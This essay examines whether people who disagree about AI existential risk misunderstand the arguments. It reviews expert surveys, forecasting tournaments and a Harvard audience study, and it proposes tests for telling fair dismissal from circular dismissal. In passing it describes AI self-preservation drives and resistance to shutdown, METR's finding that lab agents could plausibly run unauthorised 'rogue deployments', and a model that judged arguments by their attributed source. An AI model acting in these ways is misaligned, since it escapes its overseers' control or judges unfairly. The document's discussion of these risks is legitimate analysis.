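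Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. His own figures show how far this goes. 23% of respondents knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, well or fairly well. Of these, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Applied to 1,000 similar experts, those percentages give:

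| | Agree that we can always turn AIs off | Don't agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know scalable oversight | 35 | 195 | 230 |
| Don't know it well | 316 | 454 | 770 |
| Total | 351 | 649 | 1,000 |

If an expert says that we can always turn AIs off, a critic who guesses that she doesn't know much about scalable oversight will be right 90% of the time. He would be right 77% of the time without hearing her opinion. Of the experts who disagree with her, 70% don't know much about scalable oversight either, so if he discounts her opinion for that reason, he should discount the opinions of most of his allies too. These percentages are rough, because at most about 25 respondents knew the idea well, and the 15% of them who said we can always turn AIs off are fewer than four people.

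Some people who knew the arguments rejected them. Of the respondents who said they knew instrumental convergence well, 29% still thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The 29% is only a handful of people, and some may have overestimated their knowledge. But if everyone who understood the idea were persuaded by it, none of the people who knew it well would hold this view.

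### Each side can find a measure that suits it

A sceptic could cite another result from the same survey. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a mathematical tool for describing which uncertain quantities depend on each other, were *more* likely to agree that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. The correlation was 0.28, about as strong as those for instrumental convergence. The safety researchers in the sample also knew less than the other respondents about some machine-learning concepts, including Markov random fields.

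Whether understanding predicts concern about AI risk depends on what counts as understanding. Knowing the safety literature goes with slightly more concern, while knowing machine learning may go with slightly less. Both results are uncertain, because Field compared many pairs of answers and a few would probably look significant by chance. People who know Markov random fields well may also have trained when progress was slower and formed their expectations then. AI has improved quickly since the survey, so the lower concern they tended to report looks less justified now.

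Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding the idea behind it. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. This is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, yet most respondents hardly knew the term. Some had presumably worked the idea out for themselves or met it under another name. Others may recognise the term but misunderstand the idea, and the survey results don't distinguish them from people who understand it.

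### Why worried people might know more

Familiarity with the literature on AI risk would go with concern even if reading it never changed anyone's mind, because a researcher who fears AI has more reason to read about instrumental convergence than one who thinks the fear is silly. Similarly, nervous flyers can often name more air crashes than other passengers can. Reading about crashes may have made them nervous, but many of them probably read about crashes because they were already nervous.

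Safety researchers are an extreme case, since knowing these terms is part of their job. Field's averages suggest that seven of the roughly 80 people who rated the statements were safety researchers. They were far less inclined than the others to call the risks overstated. If they also scored two points higher on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, those seven could by themselves produce a correlation of about −0.17, most of the −0.23 that Field found, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

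One part of the survey did test whether learning changes opinions. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings: an essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an excerpt on the dangers of AI by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. On average they became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

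This is weak evidence that learning makes no difference. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment would probably have detected only a large effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, and someone who thinks sceptics need to spend weeks on the subject could reasonably say that the experiment didn't test that claim.

### Accusations at the 2022 tournament

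The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave 169 participants months to make forecasts and debate them, with cash prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The AI specialists and the superforecasters still disagreed about AI risk at the end, and participants on each side blamed the disagreement on the other side's shallow understanding.

Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most. McCluskey says that many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent AI progress as hype, and that he couldn't get them to "look closely enough to understand why I disagreed". He also says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant complained instead that most of the people concerned about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt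 with serious critics such as Quintin Pope.

Neither complaint is circular, because a person could look closely at McCluskey's reasons, or learn a great deal of machine learning, without changing sides. McCluskey also had one success, which is an example of a fair charge of misunderstanding. A man thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey partly blames himself for his failures. He had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people didn't, and he wasn't ready to explain himself to them.

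Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's estimate. He suspected that many participants hadn't met the arguments before, and thought a couple of months of discussion that also covered many other questions probably wasn't enough for even a clever person to absorb them. This was partly a guess, but it was testable. He also lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25% because of the results, so he didn't dismiss the forecasters completely.

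Neither side's forecasting record gives it much reason to look down on the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 questions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate and AI that had been resolved by mid-2025. The specialists expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

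### Eight weeks of argument

By the time Alexander wrote about the tournament, the institute had run a second study, only about AI, whose results bear on his guess. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The worried participants were safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

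The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history and other material on existential risk, and most of them put questions to experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

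At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, which had little to do with what the sceptics told them. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

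The worried participants and the sceptics seem to have understood each other fairly well. In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptics' side, worried participants wrote that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. The sceptics had given all of these reasons themselves. For the other side, the sceptics listed instrumental convergence, the technical difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless, much as the worried participants had.

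One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, played the role so fully that he complained of his own side's "smug dismissiveness" and said it had no convincing answer to instrumental convergence. That is close to passing an ideological Turing test, but the study didn't ask anyone to guess which side each summary came from.

Each group's summary of the other side left out an important argument. The sceptics omitted the worried participants' argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The worried participants didn't list among the sceptics' main reasons the argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous. The second omission was important because the groups disagreed widely about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among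 the sceptics. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were similar. The worried group put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarise an argument. There surely is, since a student can summarise a proof without being able to use it. But anyone who says the sceptics lacked this deeper understanding needs to explain how a sceptic could show she had it. The charge is circular if she could show it only by becoming worried.

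Rosenberg and colleagues found other differences that could explain why the two groups still disagreed. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Ngo had suspected a similar difference between himself and Yudkowsky, and it is hard to call either attitude a failure to understand.

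### Sceptics chosen for their scepticism

Rosenberg and colleagues chose the sceptics partly for having put the risk of extinction below 1% in the earlier tournament. One participant objected, in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, that failing to convince people chosen for disagreeing with you is very different from failing to convince superforecasters picked at random.

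This is a good objection to citing the study as proof that the arguments for concern are weak, since a random group might have changed its estimates more. Another commenter replied that the superforecasters in the earlier tournament, who weren't chosen for scepticism, hadn't changed theirs much either. One of the two specialists in the sceptical group made the more modest point that the sceptics could have started with low estimates and raised them by a few points after finding holes in their thinking, but didn't.

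But the objection is no defence of the claim that everyone who understands the case for concern accepts it. Testing that claim requires looking for people who understand the case and reject it, so deliberately recruiting sceptics is not a flaw. The worried participants are likewise evidence against the claim that everyone who understands the sceptics' case accepts it. They could explain the sceptics' reasons, and most of them still put the risk at least a hundred times higher than the typical sceptic did.

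The study is too small to show how common such people are. It also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how far the estimates would have moved if participants had only read the news for eight weeks.

### What would change their minds?

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer. The best was a question about whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1%. If it didn't, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. Learning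 the answer would be expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

The question is still open, but recent events make a yes more likely. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. These findings don't yet establish a yes, but an estimate of 1% now looks much too low. A sceptic aware of them should take the concerned side's forecasts more seriously, but might still think extinction very unlikely.

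The participants' answers about other people's opinions are more discouraging. The worried group's most informative question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Ngo, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group mainly trusted experts who resembled its own members, much as Ann discounts Beth because they disagree about so much else. Someone can understand all the other side's arguments and still distrust the people making them.

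### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. These respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

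If understanding led to concern, people who already knew the arguments should have arrived more worried than the rest. They didn't. Familiarity with the arguments had no significant relationship with the estimates that people gave before the talk. It did go with how far they moved afterwards:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
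| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The remaining person had heard nothing. By the end of the evening, people who knew more about the subject gave somewhat lower estimates than newcomers (correlation −0.25).

People who had already heard the case for concern had less to learn from the talk, which weakens the sceptical reading that the case works best on people who are new to it. Only two of the ten experts changed their views, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this could easily be chance. They suggest that experts may have got more out of Kestin's objections, such as that language models might grasp human values better because they learn from human writing. This is possible, but two people are weak evidence for it.

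The experts identified themselves as experts, and everyone rated their own familiarity only after the talk. Some people might have realized during the talk how much they didn't know, and so rated themselves lower than they would have beforehand.

The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was between 40% and 60%, while the median AI researcher gave 5% on a very similar question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. People who know the subject and think the danger is negligible had little reason to attend an event about a book with that title. Their absence could hide a relationship between knowledge and opinion that exists among people in general.

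Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and he and Kestin published the result for the experts even though it doesn't help his case. But people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The study also had no comparison audience. If LeCun had spoken for the same length of time to similar people, the newcomers might have moved furthest toward his view.

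### Does learning more change people's minds?

Together, the studies refute the claim that everyone who understands AI risk agrees about it, whichever side makes that claim. Learning the arguments may still tend to make people more worried. The newcomers at Harvard and the weak correlation in Field's survey fit this. The sceptics whose views hardly changed after 80 hours don't fit it well, unless the arguments have most of their effect the first time people hear them. Those sceptics had already been through one tournament by 2023, so they were no longer newcomers.

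There is less evidence for the sceptics' claim that learning how AI works tends to make people less worried. The evidence is one correlation in Field's survey, and none of the studies tested whether teaching people machine learning made them less worried.

A better study would begin with an exam on how current systems work and on the main arguments about future ones. People from both sides would write it together and agree on the answers before anyone took it. The researchers would recruit participants without mentioning extinction, so that people who didn't care about the subject would be as likely to take part as those who did. They would then randomly assign half of the participants to spend several weeks studying the strongest material from both sides, give everyone the exam again, and ask for their opinions on AI risk six months later.

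If the people who had studied became more worried than the others, and those who learned most changed their views most, it would be fair to say that ignorance had kept some sceptics from worrying. If they became less worried, the fair conclusion would be that ignorance had contributed to some people's concern. Neither result would show who was right about AI, because people can learn a bad argument thoroughly and be persuaded by it.

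## How to tell fair discounting from circular dismissal

Nobody has run that study, so people still have to judge each charge of not understanding by itself. Five questions help to tell fair discounting from circular dismissal:

1. Could someone meet the speaker's standard and still disagree, and can the speaker name such a person?
2. Did the speaker settle on the standard before knowing the dissenter's view?
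3. Does the speaker hold allies to the same standard?
4. Does the missing knowledge bear on the particular step where the dissenter disagrees?
5. Does the speaker give the dissenter's opinion somewhat less weight, or none at all?

A dismissal is circular if nobody could meet its standard and still disagree. The other questions are for identifying speakers who choose or apply a standard unfairly, even though dissenters could meet it. A speaker with good answers to all five can still be wrong about the facts, such as what the dissenter has read.

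### Could an informed person disagree?

Someone who discounts disagreement should be able to name a person who meets their standard for understanding and still disagrees, because it is easy to grant that such people could exist and then find fault with every candidate. A reader who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster could name Quintin Pope, who has answered Yudkowsky's arguments in detail. A sceptic of AI risk whose standard is knowledge of neural networks could name Hinton. Both would have to stop claiming that everyone who understands the problem agrees with them, but they could still discount people who don't meet their standard.

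Sometimes a speaker can't name any informed person who disagrees, even though the standard for being informed is fair. It would be hard to find a trained mathematician who claims to have squared the circle, for example, but mathematical training is still a fair standard. In such a case, the speaker should say what an informed dissenter would have to know or be able to do, and accept as informed anyone who meets that standard.

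Informed dissenters are also especially worth hearing. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral researcher who is very unsure about the risk considers discounting everyone who clearly hasn't thought about the arguments they attack. One of the best ways to change the researcher's mind would be to point to an expert who has carefully considered the case against their own position, especially one who disagrees with close colleagues, while someone from MIRI who agrees with Yudkowsky wouldn't make much difference.

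### Would you have accepted the standard beforehand?

People who choose a standard after hearing someone's opinion can pick one that the person fails, often without noticing. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested how far an expert's conclusion affects whether people see him as an expert. They asked roughly 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend was planning to read a book about climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns, and wanted to know whether the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The author's CV listed a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Participants also read an excerpt from his book, which said the risk was high in some versions and low in others, while the CV stayed the same.

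The researchers had already measured the participants' values. When the climate scientist described global warming as an established danger, 88% of people with egalitarian and communal values agreed that he was an expert, compared with 23% of people who favoured hierarchy and individualism. When he called the evidence inconclusive, the second group was much more likely than the first to accept him as an expert.

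Ruth trusted Hugo less after he disagreed with her, but she still thought he was probably competent, even though she had much less evidence than a CV like this one provides. The two groups also reacted in opposite directions, so at least one of them was far too confident in its own opinion. Kahan and colleagues also found that people tended to think most scientists shared the view that suited their values. People will naturally come to believe this if they only recognise someone as an expert when that person agrees with them.

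The participants were members of the public judging a stranger, and AI researchers may judge each other more carefully. But researchers are probably also prone to what the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward call naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is, so that any reasonable person with the same information would agree. It leads people to conclude that anyone who disagrees must be ignorant, irrational or biased. You Are Not So Smart's *Why you often believe people who see the world differently are wrong* (2015) quotes Ross and Ward's remark that people on the other side "rarely yield to our attempts at enlightenment". We rarely yield to theirs either, but we don't usually take that as a sign that we have failed to understand. Naive realism may be why the assumption "he'd agree if he understood" can feel like an observation.

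The safest precaution is to write the standard down before finding out who disagrees. That isn't always possible, and a standard someone thinks of later can still be fair. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, discusses Christensen's example of a school music contest. You think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, the man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you discover that he is Aksel's father. You may discount his opinion even if you hadn't thought about fathers until then, because you would have agreed before the contest that parents are poor judges of their own children.

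Ballantyne adds that the reason for discounting the father is much weaker if he is also a professional contest judge, specially trained not to favour his own students. People who disagree with someone tend to look for whatever might bias him and neglect anything that might correct the bias. For example, a sceptic who points out that a safety researcher's job depends on there being a danger should also ask whether the researcher has ever published results that made the danger look smaller.

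### Do your allies pass?

Not knowing something important makes an opinion less reliable whichever side it supports. Suppose that half of the 60 specialists who accept C, and half of the 40 who reject it, have never read the main papers. If someone ignores everyone who hasn't read them, he is left with 30 against 20, and support for C is still 60%. If he ignores only the dissenters who haven't read them, he has 60 against 20, and support rises to 75%. The standard is fair and everyone he excluded failed it, but support rose by 15 points only because he applied the standard to one side.

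Ballantyne mainly examines how easily people dismiss their opponents as biased. He describes a "Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy", in which you reason that your view is correct, so your opponent is mistaken, and since she has the same evidence and abilities as you, she must be biased. This is close to a circular dismissal, with "biased" in place of "doesn't understand". He rejects the strategy because you could use it against anyone, including people you know to be better judges than you.

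He also reviews experiments on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see more bias in other people than in oneself. We judge other people by their behaviour but look for our own biases by introspection, which rarely finds any because bias is usually unconscious. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who agreed with it did. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) similarly found that partisans in the abortion debate thought their own views were less driven by ideology than other people's. The partisans also tended to overestimate how differently the two sides saw the issue.

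Ballantyne compares this to flying a small aircraft at high altitude, where a pilot short of oxygen can reason badly while feeling clear-headed. She needs an oxygen detector because she would feel clear-headed either way. Likewise, a speaker who feels sure that his allies would pass his standard should check whether some of them do. Nautilus presents a fairly optimistic view of people's ability to spot their own biases once they know about them, and describes studies from 2014 in which researchers told Israelis and Palestinians about naive realism. Ballantyne is less hopeful, since even psychologists who study bias seem to have trouble correcting their own.

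A sceptic who discounts safety researchers because their salaries depend on AI being seen as dangerous should also discount allies whose salaries depend on building AI. If that standard rules out almost everyone on both sides, it is too strict to be much use.

### Is the missing knowledge relevant, and how much does it matter?

A person can be ignorant of something important that doesn't affect the point in dispute. Jordan mainly objects to the first step of the five-step route to catastrophe, that developers will build systems more capable than people. Instrumental convergence matters mostly to the later steps, about what such systems would do. A critic might be right that Jordan hadn't read about it, but that wouldn't weaken Jordan's objection. Similarly, an economist who couldn't explain how engineers train a neural network might still be the best person to ask whether firms would switch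 off a profitable system.

To use this test, a speaker has to find out which step the dissenter rejects, and it may not be the one the speaker expected. The doctoral researcher noticed that many sceptics concede much of the substance of what worried people claim. If a dissenter has conceded three steps out of five, it matters much less that he is ignorant about those three.

Even relevant ignorance rarely justifies ignoring someone completely. Hugo's denial lowered Ruth's confidence in C from 90% to 66%. Suppose she had first learned that he hadn't read an important part of the literature, and had lowered her estimate of his competence from 80% to 40%. His denial should still have lowered her confidence in C from 90% to 82%.

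Discounting also applies only to a person's opinion. If Hugo gives an argument, Ruth can examine it, and it is just as good or bad as it would be from anyone else. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports that AI systems can fail to judge an argument separately from its source. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.36 out of 1 on average when Loi attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK, and at 0.64 when he attributed the same text to the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got almost the same rating under both names. Loi suspects that the model's expectations about what each group would say affected its rating. He thinks sources matter when a claim is hard to check, but he wants people and machines to apply the same rules to every side. Anyone who asks a chatbot to judge the dispute about AI risk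 should probably remove the names first.

### What an ideological Turing test can show

The ideological Turing test, which Christiano doubted Yudkowsky could pass, is an answer-neutral criterion because people can state an opposing view convincingly without adopting it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it on Econlib (2011) after fellow economist Paul Krugman said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. The criterion also has support on the Alignment Forum, where many worried researchers publish. The site's *Ideological Turing Tests* calls passing a sign that someone understands the opposing ideology "on a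 deep level".

Someone who passes knows what the other side claims and what reasons it gives, so a critic can no longer say that she has never heard the arguments. But passing doesn't show that she reasons well, could do new research, or is right to reject the view.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people for three reasons that each side might give about veganism, Brexit or Covid vaccines. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent of a view passed if the view's supporters agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with each other's reasons. Between 54% and 71% of these imitations passed, depending on the topic. People who said they spent more time reading about the topic, or discussing it with opponents, were no more likely to pass.

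Brand and colleagues deliberately asked what people would say, not what the best reasons were, so a participant could pass by repeating a popular bad argument. If worried members of the public were the judges, a sceptic about AI risk might likewise pass by talking about killer robots, without ever having heard of instrumental convergence. If the test is meant to show whether she knows the researchers' arguments, researchers should be the judges.

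A short written test is also easy to game. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 American partisans each wrote at least 100 words about why they belonged to a party, with about half pretending to belong to the other one. The 746 readers who tried to spot the fakes did no better than chance. The parties may understand each other well, but writers could also have passed by repeating familiar slogans, since nobody could ask them follow-up questions. The data are from 2019, and a participant could now have a language model write the statement. Caplan's hour of live questions would be harder to fake, at least with someone in the room to watch.

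Judges can be unfair without meaning to be. Brand and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, under which an imitation passed if people on the other side agreed or strongly agreed with it. Non-vegans' imitations passed 71% of the time and vegans' 32%, which makes vegans look ignorant of their opponents' views. But the vegan judges tended to agree with any argument for veganism, while the non-vegan judges were lukewarm even about other non-vegans' reasons. When Brand and colleagues compared the imitations with genuine arguments, both groups passed 71% of the time. A test about AI risk would therefore need to mix genuine statements with the imitations and use judges who didn't know which were which.

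People don't always state their opponents' views well. Econlib describes a 1972 study in which students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. Each side rejected more of the statements its opponents had written for it than of those its own members had written.

Taking the test can also change people's opinions. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue for their own or the opposite side of a divisive issue. Arguing the opposite side reduced people's hostility towards opponents and shifted their position. Researchers who want to know whether someone can understand a view and reject it should therefore ask their opinion before and after the test.

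The test is fairest when both sides take it, much as worried participants and sceptics summarised each other's reasons in the eight-week study of AI risk. A speaker who demands that sceptics explain the case for concern should also check whether his worried friends can explain the case against it.

### Four dismissals

A speaker can fairly discount a critic for never having encountered the argument he is rejecting, if that is true. Anyone can ask the critic whether he has encountered it, and he could learn the argument and still reject it. The speaker should check that the argument matters to this particular disagreement, since a critic who thinks superintelligence is impossible doesn't need a detailed view on what goals one would have. The speaker should also consider whether his own allies know the argument, because most of the AI researchers in Field's survey had at most heard of instrumental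 convergence. Once someone has explained the argument to the critic and he has understood it, the speaker needs a new reason to discount him.

"She attributes to the theory a claim it does not make" is usually the best of the four, because everyone can compare her words with the theory's. If she says that instrumental convergence requires machines to hate people, she is wrong, but she can correct the mistake and remain a sceptic. The mistake weakens only the objections that depend on it. If an ally fears AI because he also thinks the theory is about hatred, he has made the same mistake, and the speaker should discount his agreement equally.

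"He would agree if he really got it" is circular, because agreeing is the only way the skeptic can show that he gets it. The speaker can fix this by naming something the skeptic could do if he understood, such as explain why a system might resist being switched off even though nobody told it to. The criticism is fair if the skeptic can't do this, but the speaker has to withdraw it if he can. The speaker could instead predict that the skeptic will at least double his estimate of the risk after spending 40 hours on a particular set of readings. That could turn out to be false, though even a correct prediction would show only that the readings were persuasive. If the speaker can do neither, he probably means only that he thinks the skeptic is wrong, and he should say that.

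"Nobody who has built these systems worries" applies a fair standard but is false. A person can build AI systems and worry about them, as Hinton and Bengio do. A speaker who answers that they haven't *really* built such systems commits the no true Scotsman fallacy. He could fairly replace "nobody" with a measured proportion, but it might not be impressive. In Field's survey, people in industry were only slightly more inclined than academics to think that the risks are overstated. The speaker would also have to discount unworried people who have never built anything. Experience of building today's systems helps in judging whether present methods will lead to superhuman AI, but much less in judging whether governments would act in time.

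### Judgement that tests can't measure

Someone could object that answer-neutral tests measure only shallow knowledge. A chess master can see at a glance that Black is lost, while an amateur who has memorised several textbooks sees nothing wrong. If assessing AI risk takes that kind of judgement, a dissenter could pass a written exam and an ideological Turing test and still lack it.

Much of this is true. People who have worked on a problem for 20 years probably notice things they couldn't put into an exam, and Brand and colleagues' participants could pass without reasoning well. But the master can prove that Black is lost by playing White and winning, whereas nobody can play out the question of extinction and then compare the predictions with the result. Both sides can also claim the deeper judgement, and AI risk is so close to being a cognitive island that outsiders can't tell whose claim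 is genuine.

A speaker who believes that she has this judgement and her opponent doesn't can still make predictions. Caplan, who complained that Krugman misunderstood libertarians, offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, and to take the test first. Christiano likewise offered to make predictions that competed with Yudkowsky's. Suppose the speaker and her opponent find ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, about what new systems will do over the next year or two, on which they give opposite answers. If neither has better judgement, the chance that she gets at least eight right is about 5%. If her judgement gives her an 80% chance on each question, the chance is about 68%. A score of eight or more would give her opponent a reason to listen that doesn't depend on already agreeing with her, though it wouldn't prove that she is right about extinction.

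She may reply that her judgement concerns only systems far more powerful than today's, so no early prediction could test it. That could be true, but then she can't have learned from experience that her judgement is good, so she should be less sure of it herself.

She can also point to the exact step where she thinks he goes wrong, even before she can say why. A mathematician who feels that a long proof must contain a mistake can say that she distrusts the seventh lemma, and others can then examine it. Similarly, the speaker could say that her opponent wrongly assumes developers will notice a dangerous system before they release it. The two of them would then be discussing developers instead of his intelligence, and he might offer evidence for his assumption or realise that he has none.

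If she can offer neither a prediction nor a step, she may still be right, but other people have only her word that her opponent lacks judgement.
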